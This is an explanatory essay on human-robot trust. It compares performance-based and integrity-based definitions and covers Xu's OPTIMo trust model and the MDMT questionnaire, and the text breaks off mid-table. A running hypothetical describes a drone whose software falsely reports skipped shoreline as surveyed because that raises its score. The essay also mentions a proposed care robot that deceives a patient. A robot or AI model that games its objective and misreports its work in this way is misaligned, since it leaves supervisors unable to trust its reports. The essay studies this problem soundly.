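# Performance and integrity as grounds for trusting a robot, and the assumption that robots do not deceive

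## Two reasons to trust a robot

Human-robot trust research examines how far people depend on robots and whether they are right to. It grew out of several decades of work on automation in cockpits, ships and factories, where researchers wanted to know why operators switched off working machines and left faulty ones running. Robots raise the same problem, but they move around in places not prepared for them and can hurt people. They also raise a question that older automation seldom did, which is whether trusting a machine means only expecting it to do its job well or also expecting it to be honest.

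*Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots* (Xu, 2016), a doctoral thesis at McGill University, describes field trials in which a person supervises a small drone as it follows a coastline. The drone is a foam aircraft with a one-metre wingspan that flies at about 14 metres a second for up to half an hour, or about 25 kilometres. Its software splits each camera frame into regions, finds the boundary between water and land, and turns that boundary into steering commands. The supervisor watches the video and takes over the steering when she sees fit.

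The drone can fail her in two ways. It can lose the coast because the picture is noisy or the wind is strong, and wander out over the water. Or it can return and report that it surveyed the whole shore when it skipped a stretch. (The false report is hypothetical; nothing like it happened in Xu's trials.) A drone that loses the coast isn't good enough at the job, but one that files a false report may be excellent at following coasts, so tuning its steering wouldn't fix the problem.

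A false report is not always a lie, though. If the logging software marks a stretch as done whenever the GPS signal drops out, the false entry is a bug. Suppose instead that the drone's software picks whatever actions raise a score, that the score counts stretches marked as done, and that marking a stretch uses less battery than flying it. The software then makes the false entry because doing so raises the score with less battery use. The supervisor sees the same entry on the screen in both cases, but only the second is deception. From here on, deception means causing a false belief, by statement, act or silence, because that belief serves the deceiver's objective. The objective can be a number in a program, and the word does not imply that the deceiver is conscious.

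### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most robot researchers borrow their definition of trust from a review of the automation literature, Lee and See's (2004) *Trust in automation*, which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation involving uncertainty and vulnerability. This attitude differs from reliance, which is acting on the expectation that a thing will work, whatever one thinks of its motives. A person can rely on a ladder, for example, without thinking it has motives.

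Lee and See distinguish trusting a machine from relying on it, using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent people from acting on their trust or distrust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. The coastline supervisor may distrust her drone but leave it flying because she has three others to watch. Xu makes a similar distinction between the degree of trust, which he treats as a number from 0 to 1, and the act of trust, which is the decision to depend on the robot. Both are specific to a task, so someone who trusts a robot vacuum cleaner to sweep the floor would not trust it to greet guests at the door.

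The main rival definition comes from research on workplaces. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, call trust the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the trusting party can monitor or control the other. This makes trust an intention rather than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in AI, reconciles the two definitions by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk she perceives. For example, the coastline supervisor can keep the same opinion of her drone but leave it alone over an empty beach and take the controls near a harbour, where she perceives more risk.

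A robot's trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would justify trusting it, and a person's trust can exceed or fall short of it. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit a 1987 paper by Muir with the idea of calibrated trust, which is trust that matches what a system can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

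Lee and See's diagram of calibration has trust on one axis and "automation capability" on the other, with "trustworthiness" in brackets underneath. A drone that steered superbly but sent false reports would sit at the top end of the capability axis, and a supervisor who believed every word of those reports would count as well calibrated. In the diagram, then, Lee and See measure trustworthiness by performance, even though their review also lists other grounds for trust.

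A trust violation is an event in which the robot fails to meet an expectation. A violation caused by an error is a performance violation, and one caused by bad faith is an integrity violation.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

The distinction between performance and integrity was applied to trust between people before it was applied to robots. Mayer and colleagues reviewed 23 earlier accounts of what makes one person trust another, each naming between one and ten qualities, and reduced these to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the extent to which the trusted person wants to do good to the one who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. The principles have to be acceptable because someone who consistently seeks profit at all costs is also adhering to a principle, but few people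 would call that integrity.

Mayer and colleagues argue, with examples from office life, that ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A potential mentor may be able and fair but have no special attachment to a junior employee, who would then hesitate to tell him about her mistakes. A manager may favor one employee and get her resources at other people's expense, which shows her his benevolence but also gives her good reason to worry that he will eventually treat her as he treats them. A well-meaning mentor who doesn't know how the company works can ruin a career. Later evidence gives the scheme some support. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) followed a company's employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top management, and that perceived ability, benevolence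 and integrity mediated the effect.

Honesty is relevant to both integrity and benevolence in this scheme. Words that match deeds count towards integrity. Mayer and colleagues also take up an older idea, from studies of persuasion in the 1950s, that a speaker is trustworthy to the extent that he has no motivation to lie. They place this under benevolence, because people who wish you well have less reason to deceive you. Much of the later argument depends on whether a robot could have a motivation to lie.

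They also insist that predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but nobody trusts him with bad news. A drone that skipped the same headland on every windy day and marked it as done would be predictable in the same way.

### From people to machines

In papers from 1987 and 1994, Muir proposed applying this kind of theory to machines. Her model drew on research into close relationships, in which trust rests first on predictability, then on dependability, and finally on faith. According to Lee and See, Muir argued that an operator's trust in a machine develops through similar stages.

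The tests gave mixed results. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had operators supervise a simulated industrial process and rate their trust in its automation. Models of trust between people captured some important aspects of the operators' trust. But the ratings rested mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was, and any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it did not affect the overall result. The stages also did not follow the expected order. Lee and See report that in this work faith could come first and predictability last, and that operators began with high trust in the automation's purpose when they had read a written description of it. That early faith was presumably, at least in part, in whoever wrote the description.

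Lee and See therefore dropped the stages but kept the dimensions, treating them as three kinds of information a person can have about a machine. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether the operator is using it for that. For the coastline drone, performance is how often it follows the shoreline correctly. Process is how it finds the shoreline, which is by looking for an edge between two evenly coloured regions. A supervisor who understands this knows to watch the drone where surf blurs the edge. Purpose is what its makers meant it for, which is tracking boundaries rather than, for example, spotting swimmers.

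Lee and See match these three to ability, integrity and benevolence, in that order, but the match is loose. Integrity in a person is a matter of principles, whereas its counterpart in a machine is the suitability of an algorithm. A supervisor could understand that algorithm fully without learning whether the machine's reports are true. Lee and See acknowledge that automation "lacks intentionality", while loyalty and benevolence are central to trust between people. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and add that people may ascribe motives to automation anyway as it becomes more sophisticated and, for instance, begins to speak.

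### Two headings for many lists

By 2016 there were many such lists. Xu sorted four of them under two headings. Each of the four was made for a different kind of trustee, and the last row shows Lee and See's list.

| Who or what a person trusts | Performance-centric bases | Intention-centric bases |
|---|---|---|
| Human employee | results, capabilities | intent, integrity |
| Information technology | competence, predictability | positive intentions, ethics |
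| Artificial agent | ability | willingness |
| Automation system | performance | process, purpose |

The table shows how regularly the same division turns up, but it makes the division look cleaner than it is. Process is on the intention side, which makes sense if process stands in for integrity, but a supervisor who studies the drone's algorithm to predict where it will fail is surely thinking about performance. Reliability is also hard to place. Lee and See treat one earlier author's "reliability" as a sign of performance, while Mayer and colleagues treat the same author's "reliability" as a sign of integrity. Someone who keeps failing to turn up might be disorganised or might not care about promises, and the absences alone don't show which.

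Work on robots also tends to treat benevolence and integrity as one quality. *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Rezaei Khavas, 2021) contrasts performance-based trust, which a factory robot needs when it works with no people around, with relation-based trust, which people give to a robot they accept as a social agent and which requires the robot to be sincere and ethical. The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT), a questionnaire, likewise scores one performance side and one moral side. Combining benevolence and integrity is often harmless, but it hides cases where kindness and honesty conflict. Xu mentions a proposal by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues for robots that deceive. One use they suggested is a care robot that misleads a patient with Alzheimer's disease in order to give him his treatment, which would make the robot both benevolent and dishonest.

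Here, performance trust means confidence that a robot can do its task and does it reliably. Integrity trust means confidence that it is honest, keeps its commitments and acts with good intentions. Benevolence is part of integrity trust, except where a case like the care robot requires separating them.

### Supervisor and worker

How much a person needs to trust a robot's integrity depends partly on the team. Xu studies what he calls supervisor-worker teams, in which the robot does the task by itself while a human watches and occasionally takes over. Whenever the human steers, a switch sends her commands to the motors in place of the robot's own. The robot carries them out without checking whether they are wise or safe. Xu assumes that both work towards the same goals and that the supervisor pays attention throughout.

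For supervisor-worker teams, Xu studies only the supervisor's confidence in the robot and assumes that the robot has full confidence in the supervisor. In a team of peers, human and robot each act on their own judgment towards a common goal, and neither has a standing right to overrule the other, so each has to assess the other's abilities and plans.

The arrangement removes much of the supervisor's risk. Mayer and colleagues point out that people can cooperate without trust when controls would punish deceit, or when the other party's motives clearly lead him to do what they want anyway, because they then have little to lose. A supervisor with an override and a robot that shares her goal is close to that position with respect to bad faith, though she still has plenty to lose from bad steering. But the override only helps with problems she notices. Xu says supervisors usually use it when the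 robot performs poorly, when it meets conditions beyond its programming, or when they change their minds about the task. She would see at once on the video if a drone drifted out to sea, but she would notice a skipped stretch of shoreline only if she was watching that stretch, and after 25 kilometres she may well be depending on the report.

Researchers take three positions on whether trust in a robot depends on its integrity. Some, including Xu, define trust by performance alone and assume that the robot always means well and never deceives. Others define it by both performance and integrity. A third group attributes honesty and good intentions to the people who design, sell and deploy the robot, so a supervisor can rely on the robot but can trust or distrust only those people.

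## The case for defining trust by performance alone

Researchers who define trust by performance alone do not usually claim that a robot's intentions never matter. Xu concedes early in his thesis that intentions matter; for example, a driver may worry that her car's controller won't always put her safety first. He also cites research in which people approved of self-driving cars that would risk a passenger's life to spare a larger number of pedestrians, but preferred to ride in cars that would always protect the passenger. He nevertheless defines trust as "one's belief in another's competence and reliability", because he thinks performance is easier to model mathematically and considers it reasonable to hold the robot's intentions constant in the kind of team he studies.

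### The assumptions about the team

Xu makes six assumptions about a supervisor-worker team. Four of them together limit what the supervisor could lose to a robot with bad intentions: she and the robot share goals, she can override it, it obeys her without question, and she is always attentive. The other two are engineering requirements that allow Xu to add his trust software to many kinds of robot. The software that senses and plans must be separate from the motor controller, and it must have settings that can change its behaviour while the robot is running.

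Xu also assumes that the robot "always maintains good intentions and is never deceptive". He gives three reasons: many other studies of automation and robots define trust by performance, the robot has little use for deception when it shares a goal with the human, and leaving out intentions makes the experiments more manageable.

The appeal to other studies is a weak argument, since they could all be leaving out the same thing. But using their definition has a practical benefit, because Xu later compares his model of trust with older ones, and the comparison would mean little if each researcher meant something different by "trust".

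The argument from shared goals is about incentives. Suppose the coastline supervisor and her drone's software both rate a survey by the kilometres of shore the drone has actually filmed. If the drone reports a skipped stretch as done, she won't send it back, and the survey scores lower on that measure than if an honest report had led her to get the gap filled. Software that chooses its actions by that measure therefore gains nothing from a false report, whether or not machines can be honest. The argument works only if the software's objective matches the supervisor's, which Xu assumes and does not test. He claims only that the shared goal "limits" the usefulness of deception.

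In an experiment, defining trust by performance alone makes ratings easier to interpret. If a drone veers off a road and a participant's trust rating drops, she might be blaming its steering or its motives, and the experimenter can't tell which from the rating. Xu therefore told participants that the robot's programming aimed only at completing its task and would never work against them, and that they should judge it by its performance. He then repeatedly asked them, "What is your degree of trust in the robot agent's performance right now?" He decided against longer trust questionnaires because he judged that their items about a robot's integrity or harmful actions did not apply to his team, and because he did not want to annoy participants with a long form every minute or so.

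Telling participants to ignore intentions is a sensible experimental control, but it means the results can't show how much participants would otherwise have cared about the robot's honesty.

### A tradition of measuring performance

Performance was the obvious thing to study in older research on automation, much of which aimed to prevent accidents caused by misplaced trust. Xu gives the example of train derailments that happened after people had disabled automatic alert systems because of earlier false alarms. False alarms make an alert system unreliable, but nobody suspects it of deception.

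Researchers then applied the same approach to robots. Lee and Moray had modelled an operator's trust in an automated system as a function of its recent performance and faults. Desai and Yanco, who studied remotely operated search-and-rescue robots, examined how trust changed with the robot's reliability, its level of autonomy and how much of its surroundings the operator could see. Xu later wrote in his thesis that the vast majority of research on human-robot trust concerned performance. He cited the work of Arkin and colleagues on deceptive robots as a rare exception, and noted that it was still only theoretical.

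Statistical reviews seemed to support this focus on performance. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) pooled results from earlier studies to estimate what trust in a robot depends on. They collected 29 empirical studies and could use 10 to analyze correlations and 11 to analyze experiments. The average correlation with trust across all factors was 0.26, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In the experiments, changing a factor shifted trust by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. The robot's characteristics, meaning its performance and other attributes, contributed most. The environment contributed moderately, and the studies offered little evidence that characteristics of the human mattered.

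This is good evidence that performance is a large part of trust in robots, but much weaker evidence that honesty is a small part. A meta-analysis can rank only the factors that enough researchers have studied, and Hancock and colleagues sorted the robot's characteristics into performance and attributes, with no separate heading for good faith. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, a later meta-analysis meant to expand theirs, has the same limit because it also relies on existing findings.

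### What 33 experiments measured

A survey by Law and Scheutz (2019), in *Trust*, gives some idea of how often experimenters have studied anything besides performance. It covers 33 experimental papers on trust in robots, published between the start of 2018 and the summer of 2019. For each paper, Law and Scheutz recorded how the researchers defined trust, what they varied, and whether they measured trust by what people did as well as what they said in questionnaires. They classed each of these as performance-based, relation-based (social trust, which includes trust in a robot's sincerity) or mixed.

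Many of the definitions were too broad to classify as being about performance or integrity. Many papers used Lee and See's definition, and others used one from Hancock's group, which defines trust as someone's reliance that "actions prejudicial to their well-being will not be undertaken by influential others". A robot would violate that trust if it dropped a box on someone's foot, which is a failure of performance, or if it passed on their secrets, which is a failure of integrity. Four papers gave no definition.

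The papers were easier to sort by what the experimenters varied. In 11 papers, they varied the robot's performance, such as how serious its errors were. In 8, they varied something social, such as whether the robot had a male or female voice. In the other 14, they mixed the two, for instance by varying how a robot explained its mistakes.

Only 19 of the 33 papers included a behavioural measure. Law and Scheutz found four main kinds:

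- how often a person takes over from the robot
- whether she gives a job to the robot or to someone else
- whether she follows its advice
- how her own behaviour changes around it

Pedersen and colleagues put people in a simulated self-driving car, told them they would get a small electric shock if it crashed, and recorded whether they took the wheel. Chen and colleagues counted how often people stepped in while a robot cleared a table.

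The table below counts the papers by what the experimenters varied and by the kind of trust Law and Scheutz thought the behavioural measure captured.

| What the experimenters varied | Papers | No behavioural measure | Performance measure | Mixed measure | Relation measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Social factors | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 14 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
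| All papers | 33 | 14 | 12 | 6 | 1 |

Among experiments that measured behaviour, the measure suited the research question in every one that varied performance, but in only one that varied social factors. In that study, Behrens and colleagues asked people to tell a robot an embarrassing story and give it their login details for a website, and counted how much they shared. Even this measured whether people would trust a robot with a secret, not whether they would believe what it told them.

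Some of Law and Scheutz's classifications of trust measures are debatable. Christensen and colleagues had people walk blindly through a maze on a robot's directions until it became obvious that the robot was leading them in a circle. Law and Scheutz class the time people kept following the robot as a measure of performance trust. That is reasonable if people stopped because they thought the robot was broken, but they might have stopped because they thought it was tricking them, and the measure can't distinguish the two.

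The gap is wider for honesty than for social factors in general. Most of the social factors in the survey were things like gender, facial expression and shared emotion. Going by the survey's descriptions, only two of the 33 experiments varied anything close to good faith. In one, a robot broke a promise during a game, and in the other, the experimenters varied a robot's intentions. These experiments were therefore a poor test of whether honesty matters as much to trust as performance does, and the smaller group that Hancock and colleagues had pooled eight years before was presumably no better.

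Still, the survey helps explain why a careful experimenter might choose to study performance, for which a working measure already existed. She can count how often people take over from a robot, and Law and Scheutz consider takeovers and job assignments suitable mainly for measuring performance trust. They conclude that the field should develop behavioural measures for the other kind of trust, perhaps from games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player who cooperates is vulnerable to betrayal by the other player.

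### Performance trust is more than a count of errors

Xu's first trust experiment suggests that trust defined by performance is more than a count of successes and failures. Thirty people from McGill's computer science school supervised a simulated drone as it followed farm roads, in sessions of less than a minute that each included a junction. Xu told them beforehand that the software was good at following roads but could not choose between them at a junction.

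In one condition the software worked well throughout. In the other three, Xu made it worse at telling road from farmland for ten seconds: at the start, in the middle of the first road, or at the junction. Average trust fell when the trouble came at the start or in the middle of the road. When it came at the junction, average trust rose slightly, and the change did not differ significantly from the change after a session with no trouble at all. Xu concludes that people did not blame the robot for a limitation they already knew about. (The difference between trouble at the start and trouble at the junction was not significant either, so the pattern is less tidy than the averages suggest.)

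These participants were already asking why the robot had failed, even though bad faith was not a possible answer. This is consistent with defining trust by performance alone, because a supervisor learns nothing new about what the robot can do from a failure at a known limit, but does learn something from an unexplained failure on an easy stretch.

People also differed widely in how much their trust changed. Xu began with 52 possible influences on these changes and used a statistical procedure to narrow them to 22. Personal characteristics such as age, driving experience and willingness to use a self-driving car mattered far more than what happened in the session. He then tried to predict changes in trust without the personal information from the opening and closing questionnaires. On a scale from −1 to 1, he expected 95 percent of predictions to fall within 0.37 of the right answer, which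 he considered only moderately good. He decided to fit his next model to each person separately.

### How OPTIMo estimates trust

The next model, OPTIMo (Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model), estimates a supervisor's trust every few seconds while she works, so that the robot can respond to changes. Xu built it on data from a second study.

In April 2014, 21 robotics researchers from seven Canadian universities supervised a simulated drone over satellite images of a highway, a forest path, a coastline and a fjord. They were not typical users, given their profession and the fact that only one was a woman. After some practice, each completed ten short recorded sessions, in which they could take over at any time by pushing a stick on a game controller. Every five to ten seconds, an icon on the screen and a buzz from the controller prompted them to report, by pressing a button, whether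 their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. At the end of each session they rated their trust on a continuous scale, which Xu converted to a number from 0 to 1. He did not plan any failures this time, so the software made mistakes only where the scenery was difficult for it.

The ratings depended strongly on who gave them and how often that person had taken over. They were more weakly linked to the software's own failures, and that link was not statistically significant. Xu therefore designed OPTIMo to estimate trust first from the drone's performance and then correct the estimate using the supervisor's behaviour.

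OPTIMo treats trust as a number between 0 (complete distrust) and 1 (absolute trust). Nobody can observe this number directly, so the program divides the range into 300 bins and keeps a probability for each. At the start, every bin is equally likely, because participants had said it was hard to rate a robot they had never used. The program then processes the session in three-second windows.

In each window it first predicts how the drone's performance will have moved trust. The prediction centres on

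μₖ = tₖ₋₁ + b + w·pₖ + d·(pₖ − pₖ₋₁)

k is the number of the window, tₖ₋₁ is trust in the previous window, and μₖ is the expected value of trust now. The drone's performance in the current window, pₖ, is 1 if the software found a boundary to follow in every camera frame and 0 if it found none, and pₖ₋₁ is its performance in the previous window. (Xu in one place defines pₖ as the share of frames in which the software failed, but in his worked figures 1 means good performance.) The weights b, w and d differ from person to person. b is the amount by which trust drifts regardless of performance, w is the effect of current performance, and d is the effect of a change in performance. Trust won't exactly equal μₖ, so the program uses a bell curve centered on μₖ, with a standard deviation of 0.005 and cut off at 0 and 1.

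For one participant, Xu found b = −0.0089, w = 0.0153 and d = 0.0029. Suppose this man's trust is 0.8 and the drone, which had been flying well, loses the boundary for a whole window. Then pₖ is 0, pₖ₋₁ is 1, and

μₖ = 0.8 − 0.0089 + 0.0153 × 0 + 0.0029 × (0 − 1) = 0.7882

The failure lowers the participant's expected trust by 0.0118. Each further window of failure lowers it by 0.0089, while each window of steady good flying raises it by only 0.0064. After nine seconds of failure his expected trust is 0.7704, and it takes 12 to 15 seconds of good flying to bring it back to 0.8. Xu noticed the same attitude in many of the other participants, though he did not test it formally.

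The program then corrects this prediction with whatever the supervisor has done. The most frequent evidence is whether she took over the steering. For the same man, the formula is

chance of taking over = S(131.2 − 157.1·tₖ − 9,887·(tₖ − tₖ₋₁) + 83.84·eₖ)

where S(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first figure is his general inclination to take over. The next two terms make a takeover more likely when his trust is low and when it is falling. The last term covers takeovers that have nothing to do with distrust: eₖ is 1 when he has to switch the drone to a new target, and 0 otherwise. If his trust holds steady at 0.8, the sum in the brackets is 5.52 and the chance of a takeover is 99.6 percent. At a steady 0.9 it is practically zero.

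The program uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of the operator's trust. It multiplies the probability of each possible trust value by the probability that he would have acted as he did if that value were correct, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose it assigned a probability of 1 to a trust value of 0.8 before the drone lost the boundary. If he takes over, the estimate stays near 0.788, because the formula would lead one to expect a takeover. If he leaves the drone alone, the estimate climbs back to just above 0.8, because with his weights any fall in trust would almost certainly have made him take over.

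Button presses and ratings enter the calculation in the same way. The more his trust has risen, the more likely he is to press the button for "gained". The calculation also allows for wrong presses, since several people reported hitting buttons by accident. A rating at the end of a session moves the estimate towards the number he gave, but the program treats the rating as accurate only to within about 0.1.

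Xu fitted ten weights for each participant, including those for takeovers and buttons, on the participant's first five sessions and tested the predictions on the last five. The fitting procedure alternates between working out the most likely course of a person's trust given the current weights and adjusting the weights to make that person's recorded behaviour more likely.

### How accurate it was

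For the man in the example, the typical error in predicting his ratings was 0.09. The program correctly predicted whether he would take over in 72 percent of windows. It also predicted his button presses correctly 70 percent of the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three buttons. A formula that switches from near certainty to near impossibility between 0.8 and 0.9 should do better than 72 percent if it is correct, so his fitted weights look overconfident.

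Xu then compared OPTIMo with other methods across all 21 participants. One was Lee and Moray's model, which predicts trust from the machine's recent performance and faults. Another was Desai and Yanco's method of adding up a person's button presses, counting +1 for "gained" and −1 for "lost".

| Method | Typical error in predicting ratings | Participants with a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
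| OPTIMo, one update every 3 seconds | 0.16 | 7 of 21 |
| OPTIMo, one update per session | 0.12 | 7 of 21 |
| Lee and Moray's model, separate for each person | 0.32 | 2 of 21 |
| Lee and Moray's model, one for everybody | 0.14 | not applicable |
| Running total of button presses | no fixed scale | 8 of 21 |

With one update per session, OPTIMo had the smallest error. With an update every three seconds, it did slightly worse than the single Lee and Moray model used for everyone, but that model also used an outside measure of how well the drone was tracking, which a real robot would not normally have.

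For two thirds of the participants, OPTIMo's predictions did not correlate significantly with their actual ratings, even at a lenient threshold of 10 percent. This is partly because each person gave only five ratings in the test sessions, and with five points a correlation has to be about 0.8 to be significant. None of the rival methods simply repeats a person's last rating from the first half. That guess might have done quite well, since people differed so much from one another and may not have changed much themselves. The results show that OPTIMo can follow performance trust in some people faster than earlier models could, but it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from tracking changes.

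### What the model gains by leaving intentions out

If the drone's intentions are assumed to be constant, a supervisor's takeover is fairly easy to interpret. OPTIMo treats it as a sign of low or falling trust in the drone's flying, unless a change of target explains it. If the supervisor might also take over because she suspected the drone of hiding something, OPTIMo would have no way to distinguish the two kinds of distrust.

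Solving this with separate hidden numbers for performance trust and integrity trust would require events that change one without changing the other, so that a researcher could estimate both. Nothing in Xu's sessions could have done that, because the drone made no promises and filed no reports, and he had asked the participants to disregard its motives. Many combinations of the two numbers would have fit the same takeovers and button presses equally well. With a single number, he could at least estimate each person's weights from five short sessions.

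When trust in its performance drops, a robot has a fairly obvious response, which is to act more cautiously. Xu built this response into robots using OPTIMo's trust estimates. When trust is falling, the program compares the current estimate with the highest one from the past 15 seconds. If the drop exceeds a threshold based on that supervisor's past behaviour, the robot slows down and smooths its steering until trust recovers. Slowing down gives the supervisor more time to react and suggests to her that the robot may need help. Xu tested two versions, which cut a simulated drone's speed to 60 and 80 percent, with 46 supervisors. He also ran field trials in which 12 people rode in a self-driving vehicle. He reports that robots with this ability, which also learned from their supervisors' steering, made the teams more efficient. Slowing down would do little, though, for a supervisor who had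 caught her drone making a false report.

The premise that the robot never deceives also enters the formula through pₖ, which the drone's own software supplies by counting the frames in which it failed to find a boundary. This was harmless in Xu's studies because the supervisor was watching the same video, and her reactions would correct the estimate if the count was wrong. But if the coastline drone skipped a stretch while nobody was looking and then reported it as done, its supervisor's trust would stay high. OPTIMo would correctly estimate that trust as high, because the program measures how much she trusts the drone and has no information about whether she should.

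## The case for counting integrity as part of trust

In a trust fall, a person shuts her eyes and falls backwards into someone's arms. Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who developed the MDMT at Brown University, use the exercise to show why trust can't rest on performance alone. The catcher has to be able to catch her, and he has to intend to. A willing friend with a bad back might let her fall, but so might a weightlifter who steps aside as a joke. She can't tell from the weightlifter's strength whether he will try to catch her.

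In a 2021 book chapter quoted in the HRI Scale Database's review, *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)*, Malle and Ullman define trust as a relation in which one person accepts vulnerability because she expects the other's future action to have certain characteristics. These are "some mix of performance (ability, reliability) and/or morality (honesty, integrity, and benevolence)". The "and/or" makes this definition compatible with Xu's account, since a supervisor who expects only good steering from her drone still trusts it. The disagreement is over whether researchers can leave morality out when people depend on a robot for more than that.

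Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, accept that a single question such as "Do you trust X to do Y?" can be enough when it names a specific action. Xu's question about the drone's performance comes close to this. But if he had asked the coastline supervisor whether she trusted her drone to tell her which stretches it had missed, a single rating wouldn't have shown whether she doubted its ability to detect the gaps or its truthfulness in reporting them. When researchers can't list in advance everything a robot might do, Malle and Ullman propose asking people about its qualities instead. We may trust one person with a risky task because she is competent, another to tell the truth because he is candid, and a third to help us even if that means bending a rule slightly.

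Xu told participants to disregard the drone's motives, which gives this view some indirect support. He evidently thought they might otherwise suspect the drone, though the instruction doesn't show that they would have.

Malle and Ullman suggest that performance questions may be enough for automation such as self-driving cars, while a social robot that uses language may require moral questions as well. The coastline drone fits both descriptions, because it resembles a self-driving car when it steers but makes statements that its supervisor may believe when it files a report.

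### From 62 words to a questionnaire

The MDMT measures perceived trustworthiness, meaning the qualities a person thinks a robot has. Malle and Ullman began work on it in 2017 because they found existing questionnaires too long, borrowed from research on people or automation, based on too little theory, or statistically weak. They wanted a short questionnaire that would work for people, robots, AI and even animals.

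The researchers expected to find two kinds of trust: capacity trust, or trusting that an agent can complete a task, and personal trust, or trusting that it won't put you at risk. For a study published in 2018, they collected 62 words and phrases from the literature and a thesaurus, such as "skilled" and "honest", and asked people to place each one on a scale between the two. When they looked for words with similar patterns of ratings, they found four groups, which they labelled capable, reliable, ethical and sincere.

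*Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Korpan, 2024) reports that this analysis left 20 words. Malle and Ullman then expanded the list to 32 and asked new participants to sort the words into bins for the four qualities, with a fifth bin for anything that didn't fit. They mixed in five words that had nothing to do with trust. Between 51 and 88 percent of people agreed on where the top words in each bin belonged. Malle and Ullman kept the top three words for each quality and added a fourth that clearly fit, which gave the 16 items of version 1.

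Version 1 had no items on benevolence, although its developers' reading of the literature suggested that benevolence was part of trust, at least between people. For his doctoral thesis, Ullman therefore gave 92 people 41 trust-related terms, including several about kindness. They could sort the terms into two to six unlabelled bins, which they then named. Of the participants, 74 percent used at least four bins. The most common names were "moral", "competent", "honest", "dependable" and "caring", each used by between 21 and 30 people, and an analysis of which terms people put together also favoured five groups. Version 2 has four items for each group, according to *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024).

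| Side | Version 1 (2019) | Version 2 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent: competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical: ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
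| Moral | Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent: transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | none | Benevolent: benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

The sorting tasks are good evidence of how people organise the vocabulary of trust, but weaker evidence of how they judge robots, because participants sorted words rather than assessing a machine. People are also more likely to form a kindness group when the list includes more words for kindness. Malle and Ullman themselves say that people may draw finer distinctions between the words than they do when judging a particular robot.

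Neither version includes the word "honest", though 28 of the 92 participants chose it as a name for one of their bins. "Transparent", in version 2, is ambiguous when applied to a machine. A supervisor might call her drone transparent because it hides nothing from her, or because its screen shows which edge it is following. The second meaning is closer to what Lee and See call process.

### How the scoring works

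The sheet for version 1, Ullman and Malle's *MDMT* (2019), has people rate each word from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). Every item also has a "Does Not Fit" option for words that make no sense for the robot in question. (Experimenters sometimes change the scale; those behind *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), for example, used 1 to 7 with version 2.)

The score for each quality is the average of its four items. Suppose the coastline supervisor rates her drone 7, 6, 6 and 5 on the capable items and 5, 5, 4 and 6 on the reliable ones. The drone scores 6 for capable and 5 for reliable, and her capacity trust, the average of all eight ratings, is 5.5. On the sincere items, she gives 2 for "sincere" and 3 for "candid" but ticks "Does Not Fit" for "genuine" and "authentic", as she does for all four ethical items. Those answers count as missing, so her moral trust is 2.5, based on only two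 of the eight words.

The "Does Not Fit" option spares people from giving meaningless ratings, but it makes averages harder to interpret, because a robot's average moral trust score comes only from people who thought at least some of the moral words applied to it. The option can also hide a change of mind. Someone who thinks sincerity has nothing to do with drones may start to think otherwise after discovering that one made a false report. But if she ticked "Does Not Fit" for all four sincere items at the start, she has no earlier score to compare with the new one.

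Malle and Ullman report that a form with ten items, two for each quality, still works well for repeated measurements. That partly answers Xu's worry about annoying participants with long forms, though ten items would still be too many for prompts that come every five to ten seconds.

### A robot that changes its behaviour

If moral trust is a separate part of trust, evidence about a robot's morals should change moral ratings more than performance ratings. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, tested this in a four-minute study with 759 people recruited online, after excluding another 39 for low-quality responses.

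Each participant read a short description of a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear reactor facility or an airplane, and rated it on all 16 items. She then read that the robot's behaviour had changed and rated it again. The change was meant to affect one of the four qualities, for better or worse. With four settings, four qualities and two directions, there were 32 groups of about 25 people. The airport robot's task was to select suspicious travellers for full-body pat-downs, and its behaviour could change in these ways:

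| Quality | At first | Change for the better | Change for the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | It completes its task 7 times out of 10 | 10 times out of 10 | 4 times out of 10 |
| Capable | It selects travellers | It does so by itself | It does so only when a supervisor prompts it |
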